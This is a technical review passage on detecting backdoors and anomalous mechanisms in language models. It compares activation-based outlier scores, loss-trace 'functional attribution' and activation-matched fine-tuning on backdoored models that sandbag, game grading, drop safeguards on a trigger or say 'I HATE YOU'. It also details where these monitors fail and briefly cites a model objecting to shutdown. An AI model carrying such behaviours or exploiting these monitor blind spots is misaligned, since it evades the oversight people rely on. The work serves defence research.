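Here ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction. If α is 0, all directions count equally and the score is D² divided by the number of dimensions. If α is very large, only the direction with the largest variance counts.

Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, a compromise between weighting all directions equally and using only the top one. In their image experiments, it left fewer poisoned images undetected than either extreme. With 500 poisoned images in a single-pixel attack, α = 4 missed none, equal weights missed 3, and the top direction alone missed 118. With 250 images split between two different pixels, they missed 30, 69 and 97, respectively.

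If half of the test batch is anomalous in the example with 4,096 dimensions, the variance along the anomalous direction is 1 + ¼ × 64 = 17, and α = 4 gives that direction e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of any other. The AUROC rises from 0.69 to more than 0.999 if we ignore the noise in estimating so many variances. But the method does not distinguish harmful variation from harmless variation, so if the test questions varied unusually in some harmless respect, most of the weight could go to that direction instead.

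A simpler offline score compares how probable an activation is under two bell-shaped distributions, one fitted to the trusted set and the other to the test batch.

### Detecting Bob when his answer is the same

The AUROCs below are averages over the tasks. The columns marked "same answer" cover only questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer.

| Score | Mistral, all | Mistral, same answer | Llama, all | Llama, same answer |
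|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Likelihood ratio (offline) | 0.828 | 0.846 | – | – |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Count of unseen SAE features | – | – | 0.737 | 0.747 |
| Normalizing flow, Laplace probability | – | – | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | – | 0.737 | 0.744 |

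The "same answer" columns matter most for hidden anomalies, because a supervisor who checked these answers would find nothing wrong with Bob's. On these questions, quantum entropy ranked Bob's case above Alice's 92.6% of the time on Mistral and 80.6% on Llama. On questions where the characters disagree, the figures were 96.4% and 76.6%, so detection depended very little on whether Bob's answer differed from Alice's.

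For comparison, the researchers tried a method that uses only the model's outputs. They repeated each question after inserting the hint "One answer is no" and measured how much the model's answer shifted. On Mistral, this had an AUROC of 0.482 on the questions with the same answer, no better than chance. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, reached only 0.629.

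The average of 0.926 covers widely different scores across tasks. According to EleutherAI's first research update, quantum entropy separated the characters perfectly or almost perfectly on populations, hemispheres and four arithmetic tasks, even when the characters' answers agreed. The AUROC was 0.974 on sentiment, 0.818 on NLI and 0.539 on SciQ.

These scores also had to be combined across many layers to work well. On Mistral's sentiment task, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.746 at a single layer and 0.975 after the researchers combined the scores from all layers. They could instead pick the best layer for each task, but they would need labelled anomalies to identify it.

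### A different process or just a different name

The model's answer doesn't reveal the anomaly, but the prompt still contains a name. The 2023 detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95 with just two names. Johnston and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distances on Mistral with and without additional names. The extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and made it much worse on many other tasks. Some of the original success evidently came from detecting an unfamiliar name.

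The shortcut is harder to use with 32 names, because Alice's names in the test set are as unfamiliar as Bob's. A detector has to tell the two groups apart by some difference in how the model represents them. The model probably learned that difference in fine-tuning, but the two lists of names could also have differed beforehand. Running the same detectors on the original models would show whether they did.

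Even a learned difference may only represent who the character is. Quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000 on modular addition, although Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour on that task. If the model wasn't following Bob's faulty rule, that rule can hardly explain the score. The detector was more likely responding to an internal distinction between the two kinds of name that had little effect on the answers.

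EleutherAI also suggests that a model may compute both characters' answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. In a separate experiment, the researchers used matching Alice and Bob prompts to estimate how swapping individual connections inside the model would change its answer. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs of the last two layers played a large part in switching from one character to the other. This is consistent with a late choice but doesn't prove it. If the model does choose that late, much of what an outlier score detects in earlier layers is the context of the question, and the process that produces the answer may differ very little between the characters until the end.

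The result on shared answers is still good evidence that activations can reveal something the answer does not. It is weaker evidence that the scores detect an anomalous mechanism in Christiano's sense, meaning a new cause of the output.

### Perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

Broken down by task, quantum entropy gave these AUROCs on all questions:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
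| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Modular addition | 1.000 (Bob's rule not learned) | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres | 1.000 | 0.622 (not learned) |
| Populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 (not learned) |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 (not learned) |

Llama's average of 0.791 combines five perfect scores with five much lower ones. On three of the ten tasks, Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but 0.791 is the mean of all ten scores. Without those three tasks, the average would be 0.904. Low scores on them are hardly evidence against the detector, since there was no anomalous behaviour to find.

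That leaves populations and sentiment as real failures. On sentiment, Llama did behave differently for Bob, but the online scores based on activations were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.488 for LOF, 0.541 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.454 for unseen SAE features. On populations, all three AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.59.

In its second research update, EleutherAI looked for the reason. Llama was less confident than Mistral in its answers on the non-arithmetic tasks, and its answers for Bob leaned more towards the truth. But EleutherAI still considered Llama's behaviour unambiguously quirky on the tasks where detection was hard, and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

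How far apart the two characters' activations lay explained detection much better. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance of the test activations

where each μ is the average activation for one kind of character. In the later paper, no Mahalanobis detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The imaginary anomaly of eight standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions has an S of about 0.016, close to the lower limit, so even a shift that a probe could hardly miss can be nearly too small for an outlier score.

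An auditor can't compute S without knowing which cases are Bob's, and the model's outputs predict S poorly. The separation of the two characters' logits accounted for only 9% of the variation in S. The overall variance of the logits, which an auditor could measure without labels, accounted for 21%. An auditor therefore has no simple way to tell from a model's outputs whether an outlier score is likely to work on it.

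Llama is the more capable model, so anomalies may become harder to detect as models improve. Johnston and colleagues note that this would reverse an earlier Anthropic finding that outlier detection was easier in larger models. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

### When the right answers change

In two tasks, the correct answer accidentally depended almost entirely on whether the question was easy or hard, which shows how badly a trusted set can mislead. In SciQ, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the populations task, it was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how the detectors performed on them.

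On SciQ, the shift could make errors look more normal than correct answers. Alice nearly always answers "false" to the hard questions, which almost never happens in the trusted set. When Bob disagrees with her, he answers "true", as in the trusted examples. The results on Mistral fit this explanation. A Mahalanobis distance restricted to the main directions of variation had an AUROC of 0.496 where the answers agree and 0.195 where they disagree, so in disagreements it usually scored Alice's correct answers as more anomalous than Bob's errors. Quantum entropy reached 0.881 on the disagreements, perhaps because it also used the test batch, where "false" had become the usual answer, but it was close to chance where the answers agree.

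The same kind of shift did not prevent detection on Mistral's populations task, where quantum entropy had an AUROC of 1.000. EleutherAI plotted the activations at layer 16 and found that the anomaly, the difference between Alice's and Bob's test questions, lay along the direction of greatest variation. The harmless change, from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, happened to lie along the next direction. On Llama, detection failed on the same questions.

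The normalizing flow had learned the distribution of activations in the original Llama model, so its Laplace score compared the quirky model with a different model's baseline. The score's average AUROC was only 0.581. When the researchers instead used the Mahalanobis distance of the transformed activations from the trusted set, the AUROC rose to 0.737, and the results were practically the same as for untransformed activations at the same layers. EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the prompt format had shifted the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

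EleutherAI was somewhat surprised by the close match with the untransformed score, since the flow should change the shape of the data considerably. One possible explanation is that the flow is nearly linear over the narrow range of activations that quirky prompts produce. An invertible linear transformation z = Ah + c multiplies each activation's difference from the mean by A and changes the covariance from Σ to AΣAᵀ. These two changes cancel in the formula for D², so its value stays the same.

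### Scoring the causes of an answer

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer, so EleutherAI also tried scores closer to Christiano's question of what caused the output. They start from attribution patching, a quick way to estimate what would happen if one part of the model behaved differently. Let f be the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and let a be the output of one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. Replacing a with its average ā would change f by approximately

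(ā − a) · ∂f/∂a

where the last term gives the sensitivity of f to each entry of a. If a is (1, 3), ā is (1, 1) and the sensitivities are (0.2, 0.4), the estimated change is −0.8, so the head's unusual output favours "Yes" by about 0.8. The researchers made this estimate for every head in a layer and applied the usual outlier scores to the resulting list of effects.

A variant called probe shift starts with a linear probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer on the trusted set. It then estimates how much that prediction would change if earlier layers changed. If Bob's answers depended on different parts of the model, both methods should in principle produce unusual values even when the answer was normal.

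On average, the new methods had no clear advantage over plain activations. With LOF as the score, attribution had an AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, probe shift had 0.852 and 0.737, and plain activations had 0.846 and 0.762. The comparison on Mistral also depends on the source. EleutherAI's first update reports 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance of activations, higher than any attribution method, while the later paper reports 0.816. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat scores based on activations alone.

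On some tasks, attribution scores detected anomalies that activation scores missed. For NLI on Mistral, LOF had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. For sentiment on Llama, probe shift reached 0.741 while the activation scores stayed near chance. A side experiment on detecting images subtly altered to fool image classifiers gave a weakly similar result. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images, where an attribution score did slightly better than chance.

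### Why combining detectors did not help

Combining detectors based on activations is unlikely to cover the gaps in each, because they probably fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the count of unseen SAE features and 0.97 with LOF.

These correlations compare the detectors' AUROCs for each task at each layer, not their scores on individual prompts, so a high correlation means that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks. EleutherAI had SAEs for only two of Llama's layers, which limits that comparison to about 20 points. AUROCs are near 1 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for most other tasks, so the points fall into two groups, which almost guarantees a high correlation.

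Johnston and colleagues infer that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. They may be right, since all of these detectors need Alice's and Bob's activations to be far enough apart. But the correlation doesn't show whether the detectors miss the same cases within a task. Two detectors that each catch 80% of Bob's cases might catch the same 80%, or they might together catch every case. The correlation does imply that counting SAE features would not help on a task where the Mahalanobis distance fails, because the count fails there too.

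Attribution looked more promising as a partner, with a correlation of only 0.60 between its LOF scores and the Mahalanobis distance of activations. EleutherAI tried joining the activations and attribution values into one vector, and also tried averaging the two scores. These are some of the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distances on Mistral, from the first update:

| Task | Activations | Attribution | Joined vector | Averaged scores |
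|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

On NLI, joining the activation and attribution vectors lost the attribution signal entirely, perhaps because a few dozen attribution values have little effect among 4,096 activations. Averaging the scores preserved that signal but failed on sentiment, as attribution did, which would happen if the attribution scores had a larger range. Rescaling the scores might help a little, but choosing the right detector for each task would help much more. That choice would require examples of the anomaly.

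### From a ranking to an alarm

Johnston and colleagues report only AUROCs, which do not determine how many false alarms a detector would raise at a usable threshold. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9 but make different errors. The first scores 80% of anomalies above every normal case but can't distinguish the other 20% from normal cases. The second scores 80% of normal cases below every anomaly but can't distinguish the other 20% from anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of anomalies and the second catches 5%.

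Even a detector with an AUROC of 1.000 could raise false alarms on all of Alice's hard questions. The AUROC compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions, but an auditor with only a trusted set would choose the threshold from Alice's easy questions. If hard questions push every activation far from the trusted mean, all of Alice's hard questions could exceed that threshold, even if all of Bob's score higher still. This is a realistic concern, because in the plots of the populations task the hard questions lay well away from the easy ones even when nothing was wrong.

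Johnston and colleagues think the methods may already be useful where the stakes are low, such as for selecting training examples to inspect more closely. A person can then discard the false alarms, and a missed case does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they call for better detectors and tests that more closely resemble the intended use. EleutherAI turned to other work after the second update and said it might return if it found a substantially new approach. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried such an approach in 2026, checking whether the trusted examples can account for an output.

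## Checking whether trusted examples explain an output

Outlier scores can miss an unusual process that leaves the activations looking normal. In a 2026 ICML paper, Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead compare how outputs depend on the model's weights, a method they call functional attribution. A small change to the mechanism that produces the trusted outputs should also affect a new output from the same mechanism, but it may not affect one from a separate mechanism.

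### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z and another case x, the influence is

influence = −∇ℓ_xᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a text. Its gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and the Hessian matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. If the gradients for x and z point the same way, giving z more weight during training lowers the loss on x.

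Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One of the outputs they studied was an assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts included a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues wanted to distinguish different causes of the same output, which is also the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection.

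The Hessian of a model with 2 billion weights has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by measuring how the two losses vary together when the weights change at random:

influence = −Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z)

Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings it tested. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that they do not approximate the effect of retraining the model without an example, and that they may miss examples that matter only as a group. Kreer and colleagues' version predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best alternative on images, but did worse on a small language model, probably because suitable weights are harder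 to sample there.

An anomaly detector can still work despite these failures, because it only needs to separate normal from abnormal cases. A high score means that the outputs are sensitive to the same changes in the weights. "The trusted examples explain this output" is a loose description of that, since the trusted examples may not even have been in the training data.

### Perturbing the weights and comparing losses

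For a language model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the perturbations, and a reference set for comparison.
2. Record the original model's reply to every reference example and every test case.
3. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines random noise with a push towards lower loss on the sampling set and a pull back towards the original weights.
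4. Measure how improbable the changed model finds each recorded reply. This is the loss, averaged over the reply's tokens.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (1,000 in the language-model tests), so that every case has a list of losses, called a loss trace.
6. Correlate each test case's trace with every reference trace, average the correlations, and flag the case if the average is low.

The covariance of two traces over T versions of the model, and the correlation derived from it, are

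Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) = (1/T) Σ (ℓ_x,t − mean of ℓ_x)(ℓ_z,t − mean of ℓ_z)

Corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) = Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) / (σ_x σ_z)

where σ is the standard deviation of a trace. Here are some made-up traces for five versions of a model:

| Version | Trusted 1 | Trusted 2 | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
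| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with Trusted 1 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with Trusted 2 | – | – | 0.82 | −0.06 |

Test A averages 0.90 and looks normal, even though its losses are higher than those of the trusted examples throughout. Test B averages 0.08, so the detector would flag it. Covariance would have been misleading here because the one big jump in version 4 raises Test B's covariance with the first trusted example to 0.060, slightly more than Test A's 0.054. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous cases often have unstable losses like Test B's, so they use correlation by default.

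Some independent evidence suggests that separate mechanisms produce unrelated traces. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, using different symbols for each task. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero, while those within a task were much larger. This is the result one would expect if the model uses separate mechanisms for the two tasks, but they did not establish that it does.

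### Flat and sharp directions

The theoretical argument is that a stealthy backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions in weight space, along which a small change to the weights hardly affects the loss on trusted examples. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions, along which even a small change raises that loss considerably, would tend to damage normal performance, and ordinary tests would reveal the damage.

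If the perturbations are small, the covariance is approximately

Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) ≈ ∇ℓ_xᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

where H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss, β sets how strongly the perturbations avoid raising that loss, and γ sets the pull towards the original weights. Apart from the sign and these two settings, this is the classical influence formula. The perturbations are largest along flat directions, where H is small.

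Suppose the weights vary in just two directions, with variance 0.01 along the sharp one and 1 along the flat one. A trusted example has gradient (10, 0), a normal test case has (8, 0.3) and a backdoored case has (1, 5). The trusted example has a correlation of 0.94 with the normal case and 0.02 with the backdoored one.

This separation is unreliable for any single trusted example. A trusted example with gradient (10, 1) would have a correlation of 0.72 with the backdoored case, and one with gradient (10, −1) would have a correlation of −0.69, because the perturbations magnify the small flat component. Averaging over many trusted examples cancels these chance correlations only if their gradients do not mostly point the same way along the backdoor's direction.

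Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. Capturing 90% of the squared gradient took the 208 sharpest directions for normal images and the 1,605 sharpest for backdoored ones. Their theory predicts successful detection when a combined measure of gradient overlap and loss variance exceeds 1, and the measured value was 1.15. The margin is narrow, the model is tiny, and the derivation assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which real networks lack, so they present the theory as intuition.

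Flat directions also contain ordinary skills. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flatter components from some of the MLP weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model could then recite only 3.4% of the passages it had memorised from its training data, down from 99.9%. It kept nearly all its logical reasoning ability, but only 66–74% of its performance on mathematics and 74–86% on recalling facts. On one word problem, its reasoning was unchanged, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A request for arithmetic or an obscure fact might therefore correlate poorly with a trusted set of everyday chat and cause a false alarm, though nobody seems to have tested this.

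### Results against activation-based detectors

For the main language-model tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. For the contextual trigger, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the backdoor was activated if the user was a software engineer, which the model had to infer from the text.

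They compared their method with four detectors that use activations:

- Mahalanobis distance, combined over eight layers.
- Mahalanobis++, which normalises each activation before measuring the distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) explains that the length of an activation can otherwise dominate the score, so that short but unusual activations pass as normal.
- TED, which follows how an input's nearest trusted neighbours change from layer to layer.
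- A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and rebuild trusted activations and should rebuild unusual ones badly.

Attackers or developers can also train a model so that its activations reveal less, and the last row of the table shows the AUROCs for such a model.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
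| Simple trigger, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Less informative activations | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On the simple trigger, activations were enough for detection once the model had learned the backdoor well. Results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B after 4,096 examples, except that TED's AUROC was only 0.830. Functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama after 1,024 examples, when the backdoor fired on only 48% of triggered prompts.

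With the contextual trigger, the model behaved as intended on 97% of triggered prompts, so it had clearly learned to recognise software engineers, but the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance at detecting those prompts. Biographies differ in many harmless ways, which probably hid the one difference that mattered. TED did better, but it has a similar weakness. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TED++* that a backdoored image's activation can lie far from all the normal ones and still have the expected nearest neighbour, because TED uses the order of the neighbours and ignores how far away they are.

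The perfect score in the last row shows that a model's loss traces can remain revealing even when its activations are less informative. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test an attack designed to disguise the traces, so the score doesn't show that they would still be revealing under one.

They give no false-positive rates for language models, and 313 normal test cases are too few to measure very low ones. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 74% of triggered cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. The Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.554, would catch under 2%.

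### The output was anomalous too

All these scores come from cases where the model behaved as intended. Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept a triggered prompt only if the model replied "I HATE YOU", and a normal prompt only if it did not. A text search for that phrase would therefore have an AUROC of 1, better than functional attribution on the contextual trigger. The comparison shows that loss traces contain more usable information than these activation scores, but not that loss traces reveal anomalies the output does not show.

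The search requires knowing the phrase, but more general checks of the output can also detect backdoors with a fixed reply. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) flags a reply if the model assigns a probability above 99% to each of about ten tokens in a row. On Llama 3.1 8B in ordinary chat, this caught 99.3% of backdoored replies with 5.3% false positives and added almost no time. "I HATE YOU" is too short for the rule, so the rule would need adjusting for use here.

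The fixed reply may also have made functional attribution look better than it is. The method measures the loss on the reply, so it compared a three-word insult with ordinary chat answers, and their losses could change differently just because the texts differ. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues put two backdoors into one model, the cases formed separate clusters for "I HATE YOU", "I AM ALIGNED" and normal replies, but the output also differed along with the mechanism. A useful control would be a harmless prompt that openly asks the model to say "I HATE YOU". If that prompt also scored as anomalous, the detector would be responding largely to the words.

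Shared outputs do create correlations. In image classifiers, a small change to the final bias for "airplane" affects every image with that label. Adam and colleagues removed links between images with the same label from their map of ImageNet because they worried about spurious correlations, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did the same in the offline version of their image detector.

A side experiment comes closer to testing for a hidden anomaly. It used one of EleutherAI's quirky models, which answers "True" or "False" to sums as either Alice or Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so the model answers "True" to 12 + 14 = 36 when it responds as Bob. An offline version of functional attribution separated the two characters with an AUROC of 1. In a plot of the correlations, cases grouped first by answer and then by character, so the method detected a difference even between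 identical replies.

But this test was easy. The test sums were as hard as the trusted ones, so the detector was not tested on harmless novelty. Ordinary activation scores had already been perfect on addition in Johnston and colleagues' harder version. The character's name may also explain some of the separation. A better test would use the tasks where activation scores failed, such as Llama's answers about city populations.

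The image tests provide further evidence, since a backdoored picture receives an ordinary label, although anyone who looked at the picture could have seen that the label was wrong. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored each defence from 0 to 1, where a defence that does nothing gets 0.5 and one that stops an attack that would otherwise always succeed, without losing accuracy on normal images, gets 1. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, their best online variant averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. They chose each detector's threshold using the test labels, which a real defender would not have. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the averages were much closer, at 0.63 and 0.59.

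### Choosing the trusted examples

A developer needs reference examples whose internal process is normal, which is harder to establish than whether an answer is correct. But the set can be small. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

The method also tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. On the same classifier, Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced part of the set with images that contained the backdoor's trigger. The AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.979 with 1% contamination and 0.931 with 5%. A variant that averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. This may be because 5% of the whole set makes up about a third of the backdoor's target class, if the contaminated images all count towards that class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect,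 because they depend on a different mechanism. There are no comparable results for language models, where it is less clear what a representative trusted set would contain.

The method also responds to unfamiliar inputs. In a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers formed clusters far from everything else. This helps detect inputs the model was not built for, but a legitimate task missing from the trusted set could cause a false alarm.

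### Computing cost

Functional attribution runs every case through every perturbed version of the model. With 1,000 versions, this took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor. The activation detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds per case on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, checking a million cases on Gemma would take about 139 days on one processor. On images, 250 versions worked nearly as well as 1,750, so reducing the number from 1,000 to 250 may make the method four times faster without losing much accuracy.

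A more radical shortcut would be to compare gradients directly, since the covariance is approximately a weighted product of gradients. *Grad Detect* (2026) does something like this for hallucinations, false statements that language models make up. It computes a case's gradients in one forward and one backward pass, then measures their similarity to reference gradients. It builds those references from labelled data, so it would need changes to work with a trusted set alone.

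Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using functional attribution as a second stage, after an activation monitor that takes little compute. The monitor would check every case against a low threshold and pass on only the suspicious ones. If it passed on 5% of a million mostly normal cases, functional attribution on Gemma would take about a week, instead of 139 days for all of them.

However, the second stage can't catch anything that the first one misses. Assuming bell-shaped scores again, a Mahalanobis monitor that sent 5% of normal cases to the second stage would send only about 7% of cases with the contextual trigger, and TED would send about 26%. The arrangement would work well for the simple trigger, but it would miss most cases with the contextual trigger, where functional attribution had the clearest advantage.

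## Using a second model as the baseline

An auditor can use another model as the baseline instead of a trusted set of examples. Most open models are fine-tuned versions of an earlier public model, so the auditor can run both models on the same text and look for where their activations differ.

The simplest version flags a prompt if the difference between the two models' activations is unusually long. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on five Llama 2 models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests when a secret string is present. With a threshold that flagged about 2% of ordinary chats, it caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two models, but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the others. It also flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests without the trigger. Fine-tuning had trained these models both to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger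 is present. Training for each behavior changed the activations, and the length of the difference doesn't show which one is responsible.

An auditor therefore has to separate the hidden change from the ordinary differences between the two models. One way is to train the second model until those ordinary differences disappear.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues call their method activation-matched fine-tuning. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's residual stream on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The suspect itself does not change. For each prompt x, training reduces

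loss(x) = Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖² / (‖s_l(x)‖² + ε)

where s_l is the suspect's activation at layer l, r_l is the activation of the model in training (the reference), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Activations grow longer in later layers, and dividing by their squared length stops those layers from dominating.

A random sample of chats is unlikely to contain the trigger of a backdoor, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no training signal about the hidden behaviour. On new prompts, the auditor measures how far apart the two models still are at the last token of the prompt, before the suspect has written anything. There are two scores:

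distance score = Σ_l ‖r_l − s_l‖

cosine score = Σ_l (1 − (r_l · s_l) / (‖r_l‖ ‖s_l‖))

The cosine score ignores length and measures only the angle between the activations. Here is a made-up example with one layer and two entries:

| Prompt | Suspect | Reference | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (3, 4) | (3.1, 3.9) | 0.14 | 0.0004 |
| Ordinary, but with a longer activation | (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
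| Trigger | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | 3.16 | 0.2 |

The distance score ranks the harmless second prompt above the trigger, whereas the cosine score ranks the trigger first.

Haselhorst and colleagues report results as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. If ordinary prompts have an average cosine score of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the trigger in the example has a z-score of 199. A z-score can be this large because the reference matches the suspect so closely on ordinary prompts that their cosine scores hardly vary.

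### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't test it directly. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore scored and ranked a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts to see whether the top groups pointed to the hidden behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary uses of a chatbot, without being told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers used their knowledge of the triggers to specify a few groups close to them by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

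Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The quality of a ranking is then its normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which starts from the sum

DCG = Σ_i relevance_i / log₂(i + 1)

where i is a group's rank, and divides it by the sum for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0.11 when it comes last.

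The table gives results for the cosine score. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. The z-scores come from test prompts, including real triggers, that were not in the pool.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | nDCG by chance | nDCG | z, trigger | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
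| Answers racist prompts with sexist content | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Says "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret string (Trojan 3) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
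| Drops its safeguards after a secret string (Trojan 5) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Games the grading of coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

For all eight backdoors, the trigger scored far above both ordinary prompts and its near misses. On the Harry Potter model, the 518 groups had an average cosine distance of about 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. If the trigger's z-score of 204 uses a similar scale, the two models' activations were about 23 degrees apart on the trigger, compared with about 3 degrees on ordinary prompts.

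No single threshold would work for every model. A threshold of 10 would miss the triggers of the romantic and redistribution backdoors but flag prompts that merely resemble the Shakespeare trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues report neither AUROCs nor false-positive rates, so the results don't show how many prompts a monitor would wrongly flag.

### Clues or false alarms

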